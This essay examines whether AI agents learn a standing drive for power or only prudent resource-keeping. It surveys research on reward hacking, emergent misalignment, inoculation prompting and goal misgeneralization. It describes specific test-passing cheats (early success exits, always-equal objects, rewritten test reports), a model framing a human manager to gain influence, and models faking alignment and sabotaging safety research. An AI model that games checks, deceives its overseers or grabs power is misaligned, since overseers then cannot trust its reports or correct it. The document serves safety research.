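The theorems also concern what is best for most reward functions, and don't show that any particular agent wants power. An agent with one known goal has no reason to average over goals it doesn't have, but an agent that doesn't know its next task has to do something very similar with the tasks it might be given.

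### An agent that does not know its next task

Suppose the cluster agent can finish today's job in several ways, each of which leaves it in a different state s. Tomorrow it will receive task i with probability F(i), and V\*(s) for task i is the best score it can expect on that task when starting from s. Its expected score tomorrow is the sum of F(i) times V\*(s) over all the tasks. Apart from the scaling and the subtraction of R(s), this is the measure of power with D replaced by the agent's own expectations F. An agent that cares only about finishing tasks will therefore act as if it valued power for its own sake.

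Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave an agent extra reward for keeping future tasks possible. They wanted the agent to avoid needless damage, such as breaking a vase that someone might later want for flowers. But this bonus also gave it a reason to interfere with other people. If a person is eating, future tasks that involve the food are about to become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. Agents with the bonus did interfere in a simple simulated world. Krakovna and colleagues removed the incentive by giving the bonus only for tasks that would still have been possible if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing.

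It's hard to say whether the original agent was prudent or had a drive. Its bonus represented future tasks, but it would have collected the bonus even if no future task came.

A prudent agent need not take things from others. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine a chef who bakes a cake only because it helps the restaurant succeed. Not knowing what customers will order next, the chef keeps clean plates, counter space and money available to the other chefs instead of seizing them. The chef's goal covers everyone's future orders, whereas the agent with the bonus considered only what it could do itself. However, Wentworth and Lorell note that the same chef might readily harm a taxi driver in another city.

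Economists studied a similar problem decades earlier. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, and who think a larger menu at least as good as any part of it. The economist Sadowski gives Kreps's formula for the value of a menu A in roughly this form:

V(A) = Σ p(s) · max u(x, s)

Here s is a taste the person may turn out to have, and p(s) is its probability. The term u(x, s) is how much a person with that taste would like item x, and the maximum runs over the items on the menu. Like the measure of power, the formula averages the best achievable result over an uncertain future.

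Suppose an agent will have to either draw maps or run statistics tomorrow, with equal probability. Each task is worth 1 and needs its own software licence, so either licence alone is worth 0.5 to the agent and the pair is worth 1. Another agent that knows it has no more work to do, but likes owning licences and values each at 0.5, would make the same choices.

Kreps proved that choices of this general kind can be explained as if the person were uncertain about future tastes, whether or not the person actually is. An observer who sees only which reserves an agent prefers can therefore describe a love of reserves as prudence, which is close to a mathematical version of Gwern's objection. To rule prudence out, the observer needs to know what the agent expects.

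### What each agent would pay for a reserve

Suppose a reserve of machine hours costs 3, and a later task worth 100 will need it with probability p. If the task needs the reserve and the agent lacks it, the agent gets nothing. A prudent agent buys the reserve only if 100p is more than 3, so p must be above 3%. An agent that also values the reserve itself at 2 buys it whenever 100p + 2 is more than 3, so p only has to be above 1%. The two agents act differently only when p is between 1% and 3%, where just the second buys the reserve.

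At p = 0 the reserve is useless, and both agents refuse it. The agent with the drive values holding the reserve at 2, but would have to give up 3 to get it. If getting the reserve meant giving up only 1, the agent with the drive would take it and the other agent would still refuse.

| Price of the reserve | Prudent agent buys if | Agent with the drive buys if | They differ when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
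| 5 | p is above 5% | p is above 3% | between 3% and 5% |
| 3 | p is above 3% | p is above 1% | between 1% and 3% |
| 1 | p is above 1% | always | below 1%, including 0 |

An observer rarely knows what value the agent assigns to p. If the true value is 2%, an agent that pays up to 4 for the reserve may have a drive worth 2, or it may have no drive and wrongly believe that p is 4%. The second possibility is a case of the commenter's hammer, in the form of an error of judgement.

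Changing the value of the later task can distinguish a standing drive from a sensible habit of keeping reserves. The most an agent will give up to keep a reserve is pV + w, where p is the probability that the task will need the reserve, V is the value of the task, and w is the value the agent places on the reserve itself. Doubling V doubles pV, the part that comes from expected use, and leaves w unchanged.

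| Agent | Most it pays if the later task is worth 100 | If it is worth 200 | If there is no later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudent, believes 2% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Prudent, believes 4% | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Has a drive worth 2, believes 2% | 4 | 6 | 2 |

This works as long as the agent's estimate of p stays the same when the stakes change.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a more general result about inferring an agent's rewards from its actions. It considers agents that favour better actions but choose with some randomness. Even an observer who knows such an agent's policy perfectly cannot recover its rewards from one environment, because whatever future value the observer assigns to each state, some reward function will make those values fit the policy. An agent on the cluster may therefore keep its hours because having them is rewarding now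 or because they will be useful later.

Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the rewards, up to a constant, by watching the agent pursue the same rewards under two discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. For instance, an agent that cares less about the future has less reason to save hours for later tasks. The result assumes that the observer knows how the environment works and that the agent's rewards stay the same. A trained agent might violate the second assumption, for example by valuing hours only when writing code.

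### Last tasks, prices and offers to return power

The simplest way to distinguish a standing drive from prudence is to give the agent a last task. If the agent knows that nothing will follow, a reserve beyond what the task needs has no use, and a prudent agent won't pay for one. It is hard to make the agent believe that the task is its last. One check is whether it also stops other preparations for later work, such as sorting its files. If it stops sorting its files but keeps paying for spare hours, caution is a less likely explanation.

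The agent must also have to give something up to get the reserve. Otherwise, a prudent agent with no use for free hours is indifferent to them and may take them for no particular reason. But too large a sacrifice hides the drive, as it did at 3. Testers would therefore start with a small sacrifice of something the agent cares about, such as its score on the present job, and increase it until the agent stops taking the hours.

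Operators can test whether an agent wants to keep the power it already has by offering it something in exchange. Suppose the agent has finished its last task with hours left over, and the operators offer it something worth 1 for them. A prudent agent accepts, but one that values keeping the hours at 2 refuses. Refusal before the last task is much weaker evidence, because an agent that expects a 4% chance of needing the hours for a task worth 100 has good reason to refuse anything worth less than 4.

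All of these tests should use unfamiliar work, to rule out a triggered habit.

The size of an agent's reserve is a poor guide to its motive. A prudent agent that sees a 1% chance of needing a reserve for a task worth 10,000 will give up as much as 100 in value to keep it, far more than the drive in the example could explain. Spare capacity that an agent keeps during open-ended work is also poor evidence of motive, because a later request might always need it.

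The agent's own explanation also does not settle whether it has a standing drive or a sensible habit. *SurvAIval* (2026), which measures self-preservation in AI agents, defines it by what an agent does and records the agent's stated reason separately, because that reason can differ from what drives the action. The AI in Turner's strong case would sincerely say that its spare copies were for the user.

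Behaviour can sometimes distinguish an agent that maximises its expected time in existence from one that maximises reward and survives only because survival helps. If both can choose between ten more steps with a reward of 1 each and immediate shutdown with a reward of 20, the reward maximiser shuts down and the other agent carries on. Their behaviour matches only while staying on is also the best way to earn reward, as it is in much ordinary work. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats the two agents' behaviour as equivalent and concludes that a detector must look at their internal structure, but that is too strong as a general claim.

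## Why might power-seeking stay tied to the tasks where it paid off?

In January 2026, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, examined a pessimistic argument that goes back at least twenty years. The argument is that if developers train a model on many different tasks, and gaining power helps with all of them, the model will learn to seek power in general. It will then treat the real world as one more task and seek power there too, at people's expense. Amodei thinks this generalization is not inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone, whether the model learns an inherent tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning about each task that leads it to do so.

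In Amodei's experience, generalisation over millions of training environments has repeatedly surprised the people who build AI systems, and neat theories about it often turn out wrong. This should make us less confident that training will produce a standing drive to seek power. But it doesn't give us a reason to expect context-bound power-seeking, since that is also a prediction about generalisation.

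Amodei's point about personas also supports the context-bound outcome. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much messier than the pessimistic argument assumes. That argument treats a model as pursuing a single narrow goal and working out everything else from it. In pretraining, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from human writing, and later training seems to select among these more than it gives the model a new goal. On this view, the cluster agent might end up as something like a conscientious data analyst, who books spare hours for long jobs and loses interest in the extra hours once the jobs are done.

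Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so that it doesn't have to work out a method from the goal. For example, developers could reward the cluster agent for estimating a job's running time, adding 10% and reserving exactly that much. An agent that had learned this procedure would have little reason to consider what else might help. But the developers in the example instead rewarded finished jobs and left the agent to work out how to finish them, and Amodei's point is weaker for that kind of training.

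### A taste for power taken from fiction

Amodei concedes that power-seeking could itself be a persona. A model might pick up a power-hungry personality from stories, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than they care about the mastermind's goals. This power-seeking would be intrinsic, but it would not have started as a means to other goals. Turner's argument requires training to reward power repeatedly, whereas a model could have this persona before it receives any reward. Removing every opportunity to gain power from the training tasks would therefore not remove the persona.

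The two routes could also combine. Suppose the cluster agent can play either a careful administrator, who takes the extra hours on 80% of jobs, or an empire-builder, who takes them on every job. If the larger reservation earns an average reward of 0.90 and the standard one 0.70, the administrator averages 0.86 and the empire-builder 0.90. Training would then favour the empire-builder, and the model would acquire that character's other preferences along with its habit of reserving extra hours. If extra hours were useless on many of the jobs, the penalty for over-reserving would favour the administrator.

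Amodei also notes that models show different personalities in different circumstances, which could let a problem go unnoticed in testing. So even a persona that loves power might appear only in some settings, such as when the model writes code.

### Agents that just write code

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether any of this would hold for more capable systems. One critic argued that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, visible in economics, biology, computer security and most kinds of competition. Current models may show little sign of converging on power-seeking, but the critic thought this was because they are not yet very powerful. The critic also argued that an AI that never converged on power-seeking in some form would be too weak for what people want from it, and that if someone built a strong system without it, someone else could build a stronger one with it,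 probably with less effort.

A defender of Amodei replied that an agent can recognise an incentive without acting on it. A programming agent might see that taking over the world would slightly improve its chances of delivering the software, but if training has shaped it to write code, it will think about code. The defender called this "shaped cognition" and contrasted it with consequentialist reasoning, which starts from an outcome and looks for the action most likely to produce it. Similarly, a person can find an argument for seizing power logically sound and not be moved by it.

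People use both consequentialist reasoning and shaped cognition, as the defender acknowledged. Reaching the Moon requires consequentialist reasoning, but experts in established fields mostly see the right move at once, and someone who works everything out from first principles is often a novice. Language models seem to rely mainly on shaped cognition. If the same methods lead to general AI, that AI too might ignore power unless training shaped it to care. The defender did not think this argument was strong enough to justify building such a system.

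The critic was not persuaded, and argued that consequentialism is so effective that how any particular AI thinks hardly matters. The critic would look for evidence in environments with fierce competition and extreme successes, rather than in how ordinary people get by. Another commenter pointed out that developers train agents that make plans, rather than drawing plans at random from all those that would work. But how well an agent does in training also depends on which plans work.

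The defender's case shows that knowing power is useful does not by itself make an agent seek it. But it does not show that shaped cognition will survive as developers train agents on longer tasks and reward only the outcome, because such training reinforces any reasoning that finds a better route to that outcome. The critic's case gives a good reason to expect some pressure towards consequentialist reasoning, but it is much weaker as a forecast about a particular agent. Users may only want to pay for a coding agent that plans very well within its codebase, for example.

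Neither side's argument gives much reason to expect a standing drive for power. Shaped cognition resembles the triggered habit, and the critic's highly capable consequentialist resembles the agent that reasons afresh. If competition favours effective agents, an agent that gives up reward for machine hours it has no use for is at a disadvantage. The critic could therefore be right about the danger even if the power-seeking is context-bound.

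### Does rewarded cheating spread?

Experiments on reward hacking offer some evidence about how far a rewarded behaviour extends beyond the tasks where it was rewarded. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Like reserving extra hours, it can be rewarded many times during training, and researchers can then test what else the model has learned.

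In the best-known experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on coding tasks from the company's own training. A program could pass the tests for these tasks by cheating. The models learned of the cheats either from their instructions or from invented articles and papers added to their earlier training. One cheat ended the program with a success code before any test ran. Another created an object that compared as equal to everything, and a third rewrote the test report to say "passed".

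*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises findings in which models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. The models pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. If training on useful power-seeking worked the same way, we could not count on the power-seeking staying with the tasks where it helped.

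Attempts to reproduce the result with open models have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, trained four models on programming-contest problems with the same three cheats (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). When the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway. Misbehaviour beyond the cheating was uneven. One of the most misaligned models, which had learned of the cheats from invented documents rather than from instructions, chose the misaligned action 65% of the time in one test but 4% in another, and gave misaligned answers to 2.5% of general questions.

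The test with the 65% rate comes closest to power-seeking. The model plays a trading assistant at a financial firm and learns that the board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human portfolio manager breaks the rules. The expansion would increase the AI's returns and influence, and the model can fabricate a violation. A second run of the same model did so 39% of the time, and two runs of a larger model did so 25% and 15% of the time. This is worrying, but it does not show a standing drive for power. The extra influence would help with the trading the model was there to do, so an unscrupulous agent without such a drive might also work out that framing a manager would be useful.

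Jose and Stastny found a clearer spread from cheating to broader misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. By the end almost every answer cheated, and scores for broader misalignment rose as the model cheated more. The scores did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

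By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) found almost no spread. The researchers trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks without telling them about any cheats. The models learned to cheat inventively, even replacing the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet their scores stayed at about zero on the six misalignment tests that Anthropic had used, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Both models became broadly misaligned when trained to imitate examples of bad behaviour, so they were not simply immune.

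Yudelson and Ivanov also tried a new task in which the model could speed up a calculation by acquiring more processors than it should have. As training went on, the model cheated more on this task too, but it also found cheats the researchers had not expected, mainly working out long calculations in advance. Extra processors would have raised the score, so taking them would not have indicated a standing drive for power. The model also used shortcuts that needed no extra processors, which suggests that its cheating was directed at the score, though one task is weak evidence.

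One possible explanation is that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. An agent with a strong general drive for reward should have searched each new environment for weaknesses, but these models often tried the first cheat that came to mind and then stopped. In a maze task, the model could have found and exploited the file containing the reward function, but it rarely looked. The models also cheated outside the original tasks, but mostly on similar ones.

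*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used some of the same training tasks and got a similar result. Training raised gpt-oss-20b's rate of cheating on a set of impossible coding problems from 3% to 38%. Severe misalignment elsewhere stayed near zero, though harmful actions in a separate test of agents became slightly more common.

| Experiment | Models | Wider misbehaviour after learning to cheat |
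|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, four sizes | Present in some tests, low in others |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Clear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120b | Almost none |
| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Severe kinds near zero, slight rise in harmful actions |

Nobody has established why the results differ. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that telling a model about cheats beforehand may teach it to treat cheating as a single trait associated with a malicious character. The variety of cheats might also matter. A model that uses the same few cheats everywhere may learn a general identity as a cheat, while one that needs a different trick each time may learn only the tricks. Golechha and colleagues expect the opposite, because a model can memorise a few cheats but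 needs something more general to find many. Their prediction fits the earlier argument that varied training favours widely applicable patterns. Yudelson and Ivanov admit that they devised their explanation after the fact.

### Misbehaviour that returns with its context

A low misalignment score on general questions may mean only that the questions looked nothing like the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

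The effect was stronger when GPT-4o was trained on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and code containing security flaws. With 20% insecure code in the mix, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions unrelated to programming less than 0.4% of the time. Instructing it to format its answers like code was enough to raise the rate to 22.3%.

In another experiment the team trained a model on insecure code and then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Misaligned answers fell close to zero with and without the coding format, but the rate with the format, 0.41%, was still ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models can learn conditional personas, which appear only when something in the prompt resembles their training. Similarly, an agent could have a power-seeking persona that appears when it works on the cluster but not in conversation.

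Models can also learn to confine a behaviour to the situations where training rewards it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models to satisfy simulated users. Half the users wanted approval for harmful choices, and the other half rewarded only sensible advice. One trained model told a 23-year-old who wanted to smoke to stay thin "Go for it!", but when a cautious new parent asked about smoking, it suggested ways to manage stress.

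The team measured how selectively a model misbehaved by comparing how much it encouraged harm among the approval-seekers and among the other users. When the model played a life coach and its instructions described the users' weaknesses, the gap shrank as models got larger (a correlation of −0.84 between size and gap). When it was a general assistant and had to infer from the user's wording who wanted approval, the gap grew with size (+0.81). A capable cluster agent might similarly learn which of its operators let it keep spare hours, and hoard hours only when working with them.

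### Giving permission during training

Developers can influence how far a behaviour spreads beyond training by changing the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model learned both habits. When the researchers began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Because the instruction already called for Spanish, the model did not learn to use it as a general habit.

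The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code after telling them "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, the models still wrote insecure code but were much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. An instruction that merely mentioned writing code did not have this effect. In their reward-hacking experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a gentler instruction, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but this mostly no longer generalised to other misbehaviour.

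Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction of this kind makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole during training. The agent with twenty kinds of task shows how this could happen. Its tendency to take extra resources was z = r + v, where r applies to every task and v to one kind. The instruction "always take extra resources" adds a weight p to this sum, but only while the instruction is present. The agent already follows instructions fairly well, so p starts at 3, while r and the v's start at zero as before.

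With the instruction present, the agent takes the resources 95% of the time before any training. The first reward therefore raises r by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, a tenth of the increase without the instruction. Suppose training continues until z reaches 4.2, as before. This requires z to rise by only 1.2, and p accounts for about half of that, so r ends at 0.59 instead of 4.0.

| Agent | Takes extra resources in an unfamiliar task, no instruction | Same task, with the instruction |
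|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 95% |
| Trained without the instruction | 98% | over 99% |
| Trained with the instruction | 64% | 98% |

In this toy model, an instruction that elicits the behaviour more strongly leaves less for r to learn. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports a similar pattern in real models. Across four settings, instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it better after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

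The replications also produced conflicting results on inoculation. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models that cheated had misalignment scores very close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, and in two of their tests the inoculated models misbehaved most. However, they ran that comparison with a penalty that kept the model close to its starting point, and later found that they could expect somewhat more misalignment without it. The penalty may therefore have left little spread for inoculation to prevent.

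Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training tasks. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Similarly, if an agent says that spare hours are only for finishing jobs, its statement might be just as poor a guide to what it learns from reserving them.

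The last column of the table suggests that prompts can still trigger the behaviour after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction misbehaved again when told merely to be truth-seeking, though the same instruction had no such effect on the original model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), where the training instructions contained an invented marker word, misalignment on familiar kinds of question rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned "quarantine". Even an instruction saying that the marker did not apply often brought the behaviour back.

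Whether a context-bound behaviour returns may depend more on how the model represents a prompt than on how the prompt is worded. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revived the behaviour more strongly when it put the network into a state closer to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of wording or meaning predicted the revival less well. The evidence is correlational and comes from one family of models, but it suggests that developers may find it hard to list the situations in which the behaviour will return.

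### How far the comparison with power goes

Operators normally allow the cluster agent to reserve machine hours. If permission limits the spread of cheating, authorised power-seeking should be less likely than cheating to change the agent's character. Reserving hours with permission gives the agent no reason to conclude that it is the kind of AI that grabs things. The risk would be greater if the agent earned its reward by taking hours it was forbidden to take.

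This reassurance has two problems. First, behaviour that seems harmless to people can still spread in harmful ways. When Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, the models also developed some emergent misalignment. Second, permission may not affect the other route to a standing drive, in which training strengthens a general tendency to take resources without changing how the agent sees itself. The weight r in the example grows whenever the agent is not already certain to take the resources, even if everyone approves.

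The reward-hacking experiments test whether one kind of bad behaviour leads to others, not whether a means becomes an end. To find a standing drive, researchers would have to check whether an agent keeps doing the same thing when it is no longer rewarded. The closest evidence is models' misaligned answers to general questions, which bring them no reward. These answers show that training on a useful behaviour can leave a model with dispositions that serve no task. But those dispositions are a loose mixture of malice and deception, and a drive for power would be only one possible part of it.

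Giving the agent a rule against hoarding is not enough either. Khursheed and colleagues first trained a model to follow a set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm, and then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. It learned to answer them, and in 92% of those cases it first argued that its rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% without the rule training. An agent with a rule against keeping unneeded hours might likewise learn to argue that it needs them, like the rationalising AI that Turner describes.

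Most of these experiments were also short. Jose and Stastny's reinforcement learning ran for 24 steps and Eshuijs and colleagues' for 300, whereas Turner's argument concerns behaviour that training reinforces across a vast number of tasks. Longer training might give a general tendency to seek power time to form. If gaining power increases reward in some tasks but not in others, longer training might also give the agent more chances to learn which tasks are which.

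## When does training leave room for a standing drive?

Longer training can teach an agent which tasks call for power only if it includes some tasks that don't. Extra hours on the cluster helped with every kind of job, so no amount of training on those jobs could have distinguished an agent whose goal was to finish them from one whose goal was to get more hours.

Wanting hours is a proxy for the intended goal, in the terms of Kokotajlo's forecast. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations even though its reward in training was correct. A standing drive that grew out of useful power-seeking would be an example.

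### Situations that separate the means from the end

Training can penalise a proxy goal only in a distinguishing situation, where pursuing the proxy lowers reward. Some tasks in which power is useless do not meet this condition. If an agent has no hours to reserve while solving a maths puzzle, training on the puzzle cannot penalise reserving them. The same is true of a job where the agent can reserve hours it does not need without lowering its score. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes this problem in the training of language models that call tools such as web search. Standard training scores only the final answer, so needless calls are not penalised as long as the answer is right.

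Distinguishing situations may therefore be rare even when useless power is fairly common. Suppose one training task in five offers the agent extra resources, a tenth of those tasks have no use for them, and the reward penalizes taking unneeded resources in a quarter of those cases. Distinguishing situations then make up 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005 of all tasks, or one in 200.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues define exactly when a situation distinguishes a proxy goal from the true goal. A situation is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. (The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.) Other policies that pursue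 the proxy may still do well on the true goal in a C-distinguishing situation, such as one that hoards hours but also finishes all its jobs.

### How rare is too rare

In practice, training rarely finds the best policy. It stops at one whose average return is within some small amount ε of the best. Let α now be the share of distinguishing situations in training (earlier it was the step size), and let all returns lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within ε of the best pursues the proxy goal everywhere.

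The proof compares two averages:

best policy: (1 − α) · a + α · b

proxy policy: (1 − α) · a + α · c

Here a is the average return in non-distinguishing situations, where the two policies do equally well. In distinguishing situations, the best policy gets b and the proxy policy gets c. The gap between the averages is α · (b − c), which is at most α because b and c lie between 0 and 1.

If α = 0.005, ε = 0.01 and the best policy averages 0.90, the proxy policy averages at least 0.895, so training that stops at any policy averaging above 0.89 could stop at the proxy policy. If 90% of situations after training are distinguishing, and the proxy policy loses more than 0.5 in each, its average return is more than 0.45 below the best.

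The condition α ≤ ε covers the worst case, in which the proxy policy earns nothing in distinguishing situations. When the proxy loses less in each of these situations, they can be more common without pushing its average loss above ε. On the cluster, a useless reservation reduces the agent's reward by only 0.05. If a fifth of the jobs were distinguishing, an agent that always took the extra hours would lose 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 on average, which is still within ε.

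Training leaves even more room for weak drives. An agent that values spare hours at only 0.02 never gives up more than 0.02 for them in a single choice, however often such choices come up.

The theorem shows that a policy of this kind is possible, but not that training is likely to find it. Many policies that pursue the intended goal, including the best policy, are also within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left out inductive bias, which would help determine which policy training finds. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise says that, in general, training could yield either the intended goal or a different one, but inductive biases will typically make one much more likely.

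A larger α also does not guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal. The agent might drop the proxy in the distinguishing situations it met often and keep it in those it rarely met.

### Keys without chests

The experiment closest to the question of means and ends uses a video game called Keys and Chests. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) adapted the game from an earlier suggestion. An agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and opens chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns reward, so keys are purely a means to open chests.

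In the training mazes there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

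Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this partly because keys are more frequent targets than chests. That fits the earlier account, in which reinforcement strengthens whatever reliably leads to reward.

This is good evidence that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, but weaker evidence of a standing drive. The test mazes looked much like the training mazes, and in a familiar setting a triggered habit produces the same behaviour as a standing drive. The agent also tried to collect pictures of keys, which suggests that it was attached to how keys look and had no notion of what they make possible.

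Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game to find out how many distinguishing mazes would prevent the problem. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training on a fixed mix, agents misgeneralized unless at least about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. These agents still did well in ordinary mazes, so a developer who tested them only there would have missed the problem. In distinguishing mazes, the worse they scored, the more keys they carried.

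The threshold can differ between games. In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level ran to the end and ignored coins placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced this by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In a game from the 2025 study, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in one corner of a maze. The threshold there was again about 10%, even though a mouse that waits in the wrong corner gets no cheese, while a detour for keys may only delay the next chest. The size of the loss alone therefore doesn't predict the threshold.

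### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues ran a similar experiment with shields, which are closer to a reserve. Their agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with apples, shields and monsters that chase it. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when it collides with a monster, unless it holds a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappear. The agent can hold up to ten shields but gets no points for picking them up. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

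The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short episodes rarely saw a grid without them. Later in the test, when these agents had often destroyed every monster, they still collected shields at the expense of apples. Their behavior fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present.

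Agents trained for 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained for 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. Their longer episodes had included monster-free periods in which chasing shields meant missing apples, and that experience was enough to nearly remove the effect.

The agents that collected too many shields may not have valued them for their own sake. An agent with little experience of a safe grid has had little chance to learn that shields stop being useful there, and it would behave the same way if it were simply overestimating the danger.

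The agents in this experiment also created the new situation themselves, by destroying the monsters. Something similar could happen to an agent that gathers resources. If its training tasks end soon after it has enough, it will seldom have more than it can use during training. Only a longer task or real deployment would take it past that point. Kokotajlo expected short tasks to dominate an agent's training, which would leave it with little experience of surplus resources.

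Continued training can close such a gap, but sometimes only after the agent has caused damage. In another of the team's games, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few remained. The agent learned as it acted, with no separate test. Once competent, it usually cut down every tree, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover.

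### Training that looks for the agent's failures

One remedy is to seek out the situations in which the agent does worst compared with what it could have done. This shortfall is its regret:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

The regret of policy π in situation θ is max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), where V(π, θ) is the expected return of π in θ and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. In regret-based training, a second process, called the adversary, chooses training situations to make the regret large, while the agent learns to make it small.

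Suppose the proxy policy loses 0.5 in each distinguishing situation. If these situations make up a fraction α = 0.005 of ordinary training, the average loss is 0.0025. An ideal adversary would choose only distinguishing situations, raising the average loss to 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the best on this minimax objective is also within ε of the best true return after training, whatever mix of the allowed situations it then meets.

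The guarantee assumes that the agent can see which situation it is in. If it cannot tell whether a job will overrun, even the best policy will sometimes look wasteful in hindsight, and the bound may loosen. The guarantee also allows any drive that never reduces performance by more than ε. For example, an agent that valued spare hours at 0.005 would pass with ε = 0.01.

The adversary must also be able to estimate regret. The experiments used two methods that store high-regret mazes and repeatedly train the agent on them. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these mazes. Each method was paired with two ways of measuring regret. One computed the best possible return exactly, which in Keys and Chests meant checking 21,600 orders for collecting the items. The other estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved in that maze.

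| Training in Keys and Chests | Outcome in mazes with surplus keys |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, fixed mix of mazes | Misgeneralizes until about 10% of mazes are distinguishing |
| ACCEL, exact best return | Robust at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000 |
| ACCEL, best return so far | Worse than ordinary training |

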